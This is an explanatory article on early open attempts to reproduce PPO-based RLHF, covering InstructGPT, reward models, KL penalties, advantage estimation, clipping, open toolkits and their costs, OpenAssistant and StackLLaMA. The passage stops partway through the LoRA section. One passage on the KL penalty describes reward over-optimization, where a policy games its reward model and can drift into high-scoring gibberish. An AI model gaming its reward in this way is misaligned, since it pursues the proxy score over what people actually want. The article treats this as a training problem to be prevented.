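# Early open attempts to reproduce PPO-based RLHF, and why they struggled

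## How PPO-based RLHF works, and what open groups were trying to copy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Human labelers compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 that it announced in January 2022, and for ChatGPT at the end of that year. Both used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

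In 2023, researchers outside the large laboratories tried to reproduce the recipe using public code, public data and models with downloadable weights. Training a model to imitate good answers went fairly smoothly, but the PPO step took a lot of compute, was sensitive to its settings and was prone to collapse. For some time it was unclear whether the algorithm, the data or the code was at fault.

### What InstructGPT had shown

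GPT-3 learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text, and a model that continues text well does not necessarily do what a user asks. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on both kinds of data to produce InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers 85 ± 3% of the time over those of the same-sized GPT-3, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Small groups noticed that labelers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that the extra training used under 2% of the compute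 and data used for pretraining.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning in particular. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a 175B model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), meaning training to imitate the contractors' example answers. InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4 ± 2% against it. That is decent evidence that the later stages helped, but it does not isolate PPO, because InstructGPT also had the benefit of rankings on some 33,000 prompts. A simpler method with access to the same rankings might have closed part of the gap.

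This doubt grew when OpenAI published descriptions of the models it was selling. Many people had wrongly assumed that text-davinci-002, a well-regarded model on OpenAI's paid API, was trained with RLHF. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI made it by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and highly rated model samples, and that only its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO against a reward model. OpenAI called the supervised method FeedME and used model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. After the disclosure, a LessWrong post, *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, conceded that RLHF had been an attractive hypothesis that its author held too firmly.

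*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) reported that the news led some researchers to question the importance of reinforcement learning, given how well text-davinci-002 already worked. Their doubt was about PPO rather than human feedback, since FeedME also depended on people judging the model's outputs. If a company could get most of the improvement by fine-tuning on its best-rated samples, an outside group with a small budget had good reason to ask whether PPO, the hardest part of the recipe, was worth attempting.

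### What OpenAI had published, and what it had not

Outsiders mainly lacked the training code, preference data and model weights. The public repository for OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022) includes none of these, listing instead a model card, samples from automatic evaluations and the instructions for labelers. Ouyang and colleagues did publish a long appendix with learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of epochs, the clipping range for PPO and the strength of its penalty term. Even a perfect copy of the paper would not have reproduced the commercial product, since OpenAI said in its announcement that the models on its interface came from a "similar but slightly different training method".

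Few open substitutes existed. Hugging Face hosts much of the field's open code and data, and its December 2022 guide, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, traced the open tools back to a TensorFlow codebase that OpenAI released in 2019. The guide counted only one large public preference dataset for general-purpose language models, which came from Anthropic. Most groups could not collect another. The guide estimated that this usually required around 50,000 labeled samples, which it judged academic labs probably could not afford.

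The published numbers also came with little explanation. In October 2022, CarperAI, which built one of the early open RLHF toolkits, started *BigModelName* (2022), a public list of open questions about InstructGPT. One question was why OpenAI had chosen 27.8 as the weight on a term of the objective discussed below. Another was how much the human-written example answers mattered. Settling such questions required rerunning the experiment.

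Dubois and colleagues named three obstacles to doing so: the price of human labels, the lack of a trustworthy automatic evaluation, and the absence of validated reference implementations. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), the first report of the MOSS-RLHF project at Fudan University and ByteDance, added that trial and error with large models cost so much that researchers hesitated to attempt RLHF at all.

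### Stage one: supervised fine-tuning

The pipeline has three stages. In the first, the pretrained model learns to imitate example answers, by minimizing the ordinary language-modeling loss on the answer's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\phi) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example answer, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the model with weights $\phi$ gives to that token. The loss falls as the model gives the example answers higher probability.

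InstructGPT's training set for this stage had about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs (passes through the data) because training past the first epoch improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings, even though the loss on held-out examples got worse. OpenAI started PPO from separate models, trained for only 2 epochs with 10% of pretraining data mixed in, rather than from the SFT model in the paper's headline comparisons. Anyone copying the paper could miss this, because the explanation is in the appendix.

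### Stage two: the reward model

The second stage turns human comparisons into a scoring function. Researchers take a language model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They train this reward model on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

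The reward model, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The labeler preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference between their scores to a number between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$. Training averages this loss over all pairs.

If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of that preference is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the labeler had chosen the lower-scoring answer, the probability of that choice would be 0.31 and the loss about 1.17, so the update would push the lower score up and the higher score down.

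The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. The absolute level of a reward model's output is therefore arbitrary, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores by a constant before the third stage to give the contractors' own example answers an average score of zero.

They also reduced the labeling work by asking for rankings of four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. When the team shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping every pair from one prompt in the same batch element fixed that, but a second epoch still caused overfitting. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had seen with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of unseen labelers with 69.6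 ± 0.9%. Two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so there was not much room for improvement. The third stage optimizes against a score that disagrees with a given labeler on roughly three comparisons in ten.

### Stage three: four models and one reward

PPO-based RLHF involves four models. One is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. In each round, the policy generates answers, called rollouts, to a set of prompts. The other models assess the rollouts, and the policy's weights are updated based on those assessments.

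| Model | Starts as | Changes during PPO? | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | copy of the SFT model | yes | the answers |
| Reference model | copy of the SFT model | no | token probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | result of stage two | no | one score per finished answer |
| Value model (critic) | copy of the reward model | yes | a prediction, at each token, of the reward still to come |

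PPO needs much more memory than fine-tuning because all four models have to be available together. OpenAI saved memory by using 6B reward and value models for every policy, including the 175B one. Open groups working at 7B had no comparable saving. With all four models at 7B, as in the MOSS-RLHF experiments, a run involves about 28 billion parameters. Later offline methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) do without the reward and value models.

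The quantity that the policy has to maximize is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to its own answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the frozen reference model gives to the same answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is called the "KL penalty" because the average of the log-ratio over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Since the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token, so the penalty can be split across the tokens.

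If an answer has a reward model score of 2.0 and a summed log-ratio of 10, the policy assigns it $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the probability that the reference model does. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.5 and the reward is 1.5. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the reward would be 1.8.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only near the answers it was trained on. Hugging Face's guide warns that without the penalty, the policy can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Zheng and colleagues say it also keeps the policy exploring varied answers instead of settling early on one kind. The penalty guards against reward over-optimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where a rise in the proxy reward (here, the reward model's score) lowers the true reward (how good the answers really are to people).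 This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once it is optimized against. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also classes it as a kind of reward hacking.

InstructGPT's objective had one more term, and this is where the 27.8 comes in. PPO alone made the model worse at some standard benchmarks, among them reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI countered this by mixing ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining data into the PPO updates:

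$$\text{objective}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

$D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the pretraining data and $\kappa$ is the weight of the extra term, 27.8 in the paper. (Ouyang and colleagues write it $\gamma$, which has another meaning below.) They called this variant PPO-ptx, and they use "InstructGPT" to mean this variant unless they say otherwise. Adding the term barely changed labelers' preferences, so a group that cared only about the quality of chat answers could reasonably leave it out.

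### From one score to a signal for every token

The reward model gives one number for a finished answer that may run to hundreds of tokens. PPO updates the probability of each token, so it needs an estimate of how much each one helped. That estimate is the advantage, and it depends on the value model's predictions. The usual recipe comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), a paper about simulated robots, and it has two steps:

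$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer up to just before token $t$. $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction of the total reward still to come. The reward $r_t$ is token $t$'s share of the KL penalty, plus the reward model's score if $t$ is the last token. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but InstructGPT used $\gamma = 1$, which applies no discount. The first formula gives the difference between the estimated total reward after choosing token $t$ and the value model's prediction before that choice. The second adds up these differences from token $t$ onwards, with a weight that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, at each step.

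To continue the example, suppose the value model predicted 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 before the last three tokens of the answer. For simplicity, suppose also that the whole reward of 1.5 arrives with the final token. The surprises are then 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and with $\lambda = 0.95$ the advantages are about 0.84, 0.68 and 0.5.

$\lambda$ controls how much the advantage estimates rely on the value model. At $\lambda = 0$, the first of the three tokens has an advantage of 0.2, which is accurate only if the value model's next prediction is accurate. At $\lambda = 1$, its advantage is 0.9, the actual outcome minus the original prediction. This estimate doesn't depend on any later prediction, but it is noisy because the token gets credit for everything that follows, including random variation in how later tokens were sampled.

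Most implementations then normalize the advantages, subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}_t - \text{mean}(\hat{A})}{\text{std}(\hat{A})}$$

Normalizing advantages keeps the size of updates steady when the scale of the reward drifts, but it can also change an advantage's sign. If the three tokens above made up the whole batch, their mean would be 0.67 and their standard deviation 0.14, and the last token's advantage of +0.5 would become about −1.2. The update would then lower that token's probability, even though it did better than the value model predicted, because its advantage was below the batch average. The effect is milder in real batches, which contain many thousands of tokens, but supposedly identical PPO programs can still differ in which tokens they average over. Implementations can normalize the reward model's scores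 in a similar way, and they often also clip them to a fixed range.

### The clipped objective

With an advantage for every token, the obvious move is to raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower the rest. The danger is going too far in one step. The advantages describe answers from the policy as it was before the update, and a large change makes them obsolete. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced PPO, deals with this by clipping:

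$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the token the policy chose at step $t$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the rollouts, and $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. The clip function limits $\rho_t$ to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. InstructGPT used $\epsilon = 0.2$.

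Suppose the last token of the example had probability 0.20 when the policy sampled it, and the update has raised this to 0.30. The ratio is 1.5, which PPO clips to 1.2. With the raw advantage of 0.5, the unclipped product is 0.75 and the clipped one is 0.6, and the objective uses the smaller of the two. Any probability above 0.24 also gives 0.6, so raising this token's probability further doesn't increase the objective.

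The minimum matters when the advantage is negative. With an advantage of −0.5 and the same ratio, the two products are −0.75 and −0.6, and the minimum is −0.75. The clip therefore has no effect, and the objective keeps its full incentive to bring the probability of a bad token back down. The 2017 paper calls the objective a pessimistic bound because it ignores changes past the clipping limit only when they would improve the objective. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a way to approximate a trust region with little computation. A trust region is a hard limit on how much the policy may change per update, which an older algorithm called TRPO enforced with computationally expensive second-order calculations.

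This kind of clip only removes the incentive to push the ratio further. The ratio can still overshoot, because updates made for other tokens change the same weights. The clip also doesn't limit drift over a whole run, because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is replaced with the current policy each round. Ouyang and colleagues trained on 256,000 rollouts in batches of 512, which makes 500 rounds, and a token whose probability rose by the full 20% in just ten of them would end up about six times as likely. The KL penalty is what keeps the policy near its starting point over the long run. Someone who confuses the two when tuning can get a run that looks stable from round to round but still drifts far from the starting policy.

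The value model trains alongside the policy, on a plain squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{V}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\psi(s_t) - \hat{R}_t\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the value model's weights and $\hat{R}_t$ for the reward received from token $t$ onwards, which is 1.5 at all three tokens in the example. The predictions of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 were too low by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so the average squared error is about 0.52. The update makes the predictions somewhat better for the next round.

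The value model's starting point therefore matters, because early in a run the value model's errors go directly into the advantages, and from there into the policy. OpenAI started the value model from the reward model. It used a 6B reward model partly to save compute and partly because it found that training a 175B one could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a starting point for the value model.

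## The first open toolkits and OpenAssistant: what a PPO run cost

To try the recipe, an outside group needed a program that could hold all four models in memory and alternate between generating answers and updating weights. The programs available in 2022 suited small models. Over the next year, a few toolkits extended PPO to models with billions of parameters, and a volunteer project called OpenAssistant used one of them to train an open counterpart to ChatGPT.

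### The toolkits

The oldest of these toolkits is TRL, short for Transformer Reinforcement Learning. Leandro von Werra started it in 2019 as a PyTorch version of OpenAI's early preference-tuning work, for small jobs such as changing the sentiment of a model's text. CarperAI founder Louis Castricato recalls in an interview with the Interconnects newsletter, *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, that when he tried PPO with language models in 2021, he found TRL abandoned and very buggy. He and Alexander Havrilla copied its code to add support for DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models on many GPUs, and planned to contribute their changes back. They ended up rewriting the whole library as trlX. Hugging Face later revived TRL and extended it in a similar direction.

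Rajkumar Ramamurthy and colleagues released RL4LMs in 2022 for reinforcement learning with mid-sized models on many text tasks. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft's DeepSpeed team, describes a single script that takes a pretrained model through all three InstructGPT stages. The toolkit also has two optional InstructGPT features that other projects often left out: mixing pretraining data into the PPO updates, and keeping a running average of the policy's weights to use as the final model. ColossalChat, the RLHF program built on the Colossal-AI training library, competed directly with DeepSpeed-Chat.

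In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) compared four of these toolkits on seven features: online and offline reinforcement learning, three ways of splitting a model across GPUs, low-rank adaptation (LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen) and automated searches over settings. They credited trlX with all seven, DeepSpeed-Chat with four, TRL with three and RL4LMs with one. They built trlX and chose the features themselves, but the toolkits did differ in scale. They trained models of up to 70 billion parameters with trlX, a size they called unprecedented for open RLHF.

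### Memory

Training a weight takes more memory than storing it. In half precision a weight occupies 2 bytes. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every trainable weight, at 4 bytes each, which adds 8. A 7B model in training therefore takes 70 GB, and a frozen one takes 14 GB. With two models in training and two frozen, a PPO run needs:

$$\underbrace{2 \times 7 \times (2+8)}_{\text{policy and value model}} + \underbrace{2 \times 7 \times 2}_{\text{reference and reward model}} = 140 + 28 = 168 \text{ GB}$$

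Gradients add another 28 GB during an update, and activations, the intermediate results the update needs, take up more memory still. The A100, Nvidia's standard data-center GPU of the period, had 40 or 80 GB, so a 7B run needed at least three 80 GB cards before it processed any text. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model takes 70 GB by the same count, less than half as much.

One way to reduce memory use is to attach the value model to the policy as an extra output layer. This leaves the three full-sized models that Havrilla and colleagues count and lowers the 7B total to 98 GB. trlX also offers what its developers call a Hydra architecture, which freezes the policy's lower layers. Frozen layers need no Adam averages, and the policy and reference model can share one copy of them because they are identical in both. If half of a 7B policy is frozen, its weights take 14 GB, Adam takes 28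 GB and the reference model's separate upper half takes 7 GB. The total is 49 GB, compared with 84 GB for a fully trainable policy and a separate reference model.

This saving of roughly 42% is close to what Havrilla and colleagues measured. On a sentiment task, with models from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, they could freeze about half the layers before the highest achievable reward fell. For the larger models, this saved nearly 50% of the memory. On harder tasks, freezing also made training more stable, because a partly frozen policy stays closer to its starting point, and in some cases they could drop the KL penalty. LoRA saved more, cutting memory to a third for a 6.9B model on the sentiment task.

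The largest saving came from shrinking the reward and value models, as OpenAI had done. Yao and colleagues paired a 13B policy with a 350-million-parameter reward model. By the count above, that setup takes about 160 GB, while four 13B models would take 312 GB. The design is legitimate, but it needs less compute than the one most open groups ended up with, so DeepSpeed-Chat's published run times are not directly comparable to theirs.

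### Time and money

A PPO run spends much of its time writing answers. To generate 256 tokens, the policy has to run 256 times, once per token, whereas an update processes the whole prompt and answer together in a couple of passes. Yao and colleagues estimate that generation makes up only about 20% of the computation in their setup, yet it can dominate the running time, because each small step leaves the GPU waiting on its memory. Havrilla and colleagues found that a rollout could take up to ten times as long as a combined forward and backward pass. They ran PPO for four epochs on each batch of rollouts, so in the worst case the split was about ten parts writing to four parts learning, or 71% of the time spent on generation. (This ignores the time needed to score the answers.)

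DeepSpeed-Chat's main technical idea was to treat the two jobs differently. Its engine splits the policy across GPUs in one way for training and in another for generation, and rearranges its memory as it switches. Yao and colleagues then timed PPO on OPT, Meta's family of open models, and priced the runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud:

| Policy | 8 × A100, 40 GB | 8 × A100, 80 GB | 64 × A100, 80 GB |
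|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 5.7 hours | 4.1 hours ($132) | not given |
| OPT-13B | 10.8 hours | 9 hours ($290) | 1.25 hours ($320) |
| OPT-30B | 1.85 days | 18 hours ($580) | 4 hours ($1,024) |
| OPT-66B | not given | 2.1 days ($1,620) | 7.5 hours ($1,920) |
| OPT-175B | not given | not given | 20 hours ($5,120) |

The prices work out to about $4 per GPU-hour. Each run makes one pass over 131,900 prompts, about half the number of rollouts OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Prompts and answers are 256 tokens each. The table covers only the PPO stage, but the earlier stages add little. For the 13B model on the 40 GB cards, supervised fine-tuning took 2.5 hours and training the small reward model took 15 minutes, so PPO accounted for nearly four fifths of the 13.6-hour total.

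A few hundred dollars is cheap, but that doesn't rule out cost as an obstacle, because the table describes a favorable case. The 13B and 66B times match end-to-end examples that used the 350M reward model. According to Havrilla and colleagues, the 30B and 66B results on 64 GPUs also relied on LoRA, so those runs did not train all of the model's weights.

The speeds are also hard to pin down. Yao and colleagues, who developed DeepSpeed-Chat, report that it was 6 to 19 times as fast as Colossal-AI on a machine with eight 40 GB GPUs, and 1.4 to 10.5 times as fast as a plain Hugging Face setup. They also report that Colossal-AI could not go beyond 6.7B on that machine, while DeepSpeed-Chat reached 50B. Havrilla and colleagues, who developed trlX, measured almost the same speed for both toolkits at 6.7B, with 0.44 samples per second per GPU for DeepSpeed-Chat and 0.41 for trlX. The 4.1 hours in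 the table imply about 1.1 samples per second per GPU for DeepSpeed-Chat, more than twice what the trlX team measured. Differences in hardware or settings could explain this. At the slower rate, the $132 run would take over ten hours and cost about $330.

A bigger omission is that Yao and colleagues reported no win rates. They illustrated the quality of their models with a sample conversation in which the assistant explains Microsoft to a six-year-old. Their table therefore shows what it took to finish a PPO run, but not whether the finished policy was better than the SFT model it started from.

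### What trlX's runs achieved

The trlX paper gives better evidence of improvement. Havrilla and colleagues tried to replicate OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts and Anthropic's on helpful dialogue, using openly available models of up to 20 billion parameters. They hired people to compare each PPO model's outputs with those of an SFT model of the same size. PPO won more than 70% of comparisons on summaries at 6B and 20B, and at least 60% on dialogue at every size from 160 million parameters up. The dialogue reward model picked the preferred answer in 72% of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as InstructGPT's.

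So PPO did work outside the large laboratories, at least on these tasks, but the paper also describes how easily it went wrong. If a run lasted too long or the KL penalty was too weak, the policy overfitted heavily to the reward model, and the team relied on early stopping to prevent this. Batches needed at least 128 samples, and the learning rate had to be about a tenth of the one used for supervised fine-tuning. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation helped significantly, but only when the team did not also subtract the running mean.

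Someone copying these settings would have found that the main text and appendix disagree. The main text gives a KL coefficient of 0.005 and keeps eight layers of the policy trainable, while the appendix gives 0.01 and freezes eight layers. The second discrepancy looks like a slip, but training eight layers of a 20B model is quite different from training all but eight.

The team also trained models with implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns from a fixed set of labeled answers without generating new ones. It needs no reward model, since every preferred answer counts as +1 and every rejected one as −1. These labels worked better than the reward model's scores, which Havrilla and colleagues attributed to the reward model sometimes ranking a pair in the wrong order. ILQL came close to PPO's win rates with a small fraction of the compute and was much less prone to overfitting. This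 was an early sign that the compute-heavy part of RLHF might be avoidable.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused the 6.9B model's drop on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The base model scored 0.151, its SFT version 0.027 and the PPO model trained from that SFT version 0.030. A model that went straight from pretraining to PPO scored 0.149. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, had blamed PPO for the drops in general ability they saw at OpenAI. The human comparisons didn't include the models that skipped SFT, so it is unclear how well they worked as assistants. Skipping SFT was also only feasible at 6B and above.

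### The runs that failed

Published results come from the runs that finished, but Castricato also discusses the others in Interconnects. He says the secret to getting PPO to work well is to launch many runs and kill the bad ones quickly, and that the first three or four gradient steps are usually enough to identify them. He gives the example of starting 300 runs and killing 99% of them, which leaves three that might be any good.

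The DeepSpeed-Chat prices allow a rough estimate of what this would cost. With batches of 1,024, one pass over 131,900 prompts takes about 129 updates. At $290 for a full 13B run, 297 runs stopped after four updates each would cost about $2,700, and three complete runs would cost another $870. The total of roughly $3,500 is twelve times the price of a single run. This assumes that every bad run can be identified within four updates, and a run that collapses halfway through would cost far more than one stopped that early.

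CarperAI typically used about 100 GPUs for PPO at around 70 billion parameters, which would cost $9,600 a day at the Azure rate above. Castricato says it took an "insane" number of tricks to get PPO to work at that size. One was to train the value model by itself before training the policy, which keeps the value model's early errors out of the policy's first updates.

The software infrastructure was as much trouble as the algorithm. trlX trained with Nvidia's Megatron but generated rollouts with different software from the system Megatron expected. After every update, trlX had to send the new weights across the network from Megatron to the generation software, and Castricato doesn't think the team ever found an efficient way to do it. He also recalls that CPU overhead took something like 80% of the total time at one point. The team considered rewriting the Python code that connected the two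 systems in a faster language, such as Rust.

CarperAI had designed trlX for companies with large clusters and their own engineers, but the first wave of interest after ChatGPT's release came from bloggers and hobbyists, some of whom wanted help with 400-million-parameter models. Castricato says PPO doesn't make sense for "random hackers" because doing it really well takes infrastructure that most people don't have and won't pay for.

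### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant had no budget and relied on volunteers, who wrote prompts, answered them as if they were the assistant, and rated and ranked each other's answers on a website. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues released the data in April 2023 with the paper *OpenAssistant Conversations*. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, from more than 13,500 volunteers. Redmond AI donated the training compute. The volunteers were not representative of users. A small number of them wrote much of the data, and in a survey of 270, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26.

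Several people ranked the same set of answers, and the project merged their rankings using Tideman's method, a voting procedure also known as ranked pairs. The method accepts the strongest preferences first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Suppose two volunteers rank three answers in the order A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three put A above C and B above C, so the method accepts those preferences first. It then accepts A over B, which two of the three prefer. The merged ranking is therefore A, B, C. The reward model learned from pairs of differently ranked answers, using the same loss as InstructGPT's reward model.

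In the last stage, the team used trlX to run PPO on an SFT model, with a KL penalty on each token. Its second PPO model based on LLaMA, which Meta had released to researchers that February, went online on 8 May 2023 as OpenAssistant's *oasst-rlhf-2-llama-30b-7k-steps-xor* (2023). Meta's license did not allow LLaMA-based weights to be shared directly, so OpenAssistant published a file that produces the model only when combined with Meta's original weights.

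A later version of the paper compares a third PPO model with an SFT model of the same size, alongside two SFT models based on Falcon, a family of open models from Abu Dhabi, and ChatGPT itself:

| Model | Average of seven language tasks | Vicuna Elo | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B, SFT | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, PPO | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
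| Falcon 40B, SFT on top-ranked threads only | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, SFT on mixed datasets | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | not given | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

PPO clearly helped in one column, Vicuna Elo, which turns a language model's judgments of answers into chess-style ratings. The 89-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 63%. The other columns show little change or a loss, though the drop in coding is about eight of HumanEval's 164 problems and could be noise.

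Among the Falcon models, changing the supervised training data moved the Elo rating by 139 points, more than the gain from PPO. The Falcon model trained only on top-ranked threads also beat ChatGPT on Elo but solved only 9% of the coding problems, compared with ChatGPT's 72%, so a high rating from this judge is weak evidence of what a model can do.

Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged that their PPO models did not show the uniform, significant improvement over SFT that Ouyang and colleagues had reported, although many users told them the models followed instructions more closely. They suspected that the rankings were the cause. OpenAI's labelers had compared answers written by OpenAI's own SFT model, while OpenAssistant's volunteers had compared answers written by other volunteers, because the project was already collecting those rankings to check quality and filter spam. The reward model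 had therefore learned to tell better human answers from worse ones, but during PPO it had to score text from a language model, whose mistakes may look quite different.

This explanation is plausible, and trlX's own results give it some support. The same software produced consistent gains on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the pairs do compare answers from language models. This evidence is limited, though, because trlX's win rates on that data started at 60%, about what OpenAssistant's Elo gap implies, and the two projects used different judges and base models. Settling the question would have required collecting rankings of the SFT model's own answers and retraining the reward model, which the OpenAssistant team said it planned to do.

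## StackLLaMA: RLHF on a 7B model with Stack Exchange votes

OpenAssistant relied on volunteers for its data, but Hugging Face avoided new labeling by using votes that people had already cast online. On 5 April 2023 it published *StackLLaMA*, a tutorial in which Edward Beeching, Younes Belkada and colleagues trained the 7B LLaMA model to answer questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. They carried out all three InstructGPT stages with TRL, the toolkit Hugging Face had revived, and released the code, the weights they had trained and an online demo.

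### From votes to preference pairs

Stack Exchange users can vote an answer up or down, and the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. The team combined these signals into a score, using a rule from Askell and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021):

$$s = \begin{cases} \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + a & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

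Here $u$ is the answer's vote count, and $a$ is 1 if the questioner accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 vote to 3 adds as much to the score as going from 15 to 31.

Because scores are rounded, unaccepted answers with 5 to 10 votes all score 3, and those with 11 to 21 votes all score 4. Answers with 10 and 11 votes therefore differ by a full point. An accepted answer with 3 votes ties with an unaccepted one with 10.

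Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, the card for the processed dataset, lists the remaining steps. The team converted the answers from HTML to Markdown, paired each answer with a lower-scoring answer to the same question, and kept at most ten pairs per question. Without the cap, a question with 20 answers could produce up to 190 pairs. The final dataset has more than 10 million pairs. Each pair records only which answer scored higher, so a difference of one vote can count as much in training as a difference of a thousand.

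Votes are a reasonable sign that readers found an answer useful, but other things affect them. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng et al., 2023) points out that an answer's position on the page influences voters, and that popular answers attract more votes because they are already popular. Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, voters can also choose one answer without reading the others. Older answers have had longer to collect votes, and the scoring rule doesn't adjust for an answer's age.

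The votes also covered only human-written answers, a limitation that OpenAssistant suspected in its own rankings. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained a small preference model (about 220 million parameters) on Stack Exchange votes alone. They tested it on answers that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna had written to 500 difficult research questions. The model agreed with the majority of human judges on 38% of pairs, worse than guessing. Agreement rose above 50% only after the team added training pairs of ChatGPT answers, and reached 67% with further kinds of constructed pairs. StackLLaMA's reward model was much larger, but it was also trained only on pairs from votes.

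### Fitting the model on one GPU

Full training of a 7B model takes 70 GB of memory, so the team loaded the model in 8-bit and trained it with LoRA.

8-bit loading stores each weight in one byte instead of two, so the 7B model takes 7 GB. Such coarse weights are hard to train directly, because most updates are smaller than the gap between neighboring values. LoRA leaves them frozen and trains a correction to selected matrices, usually those in the attention layers:

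$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

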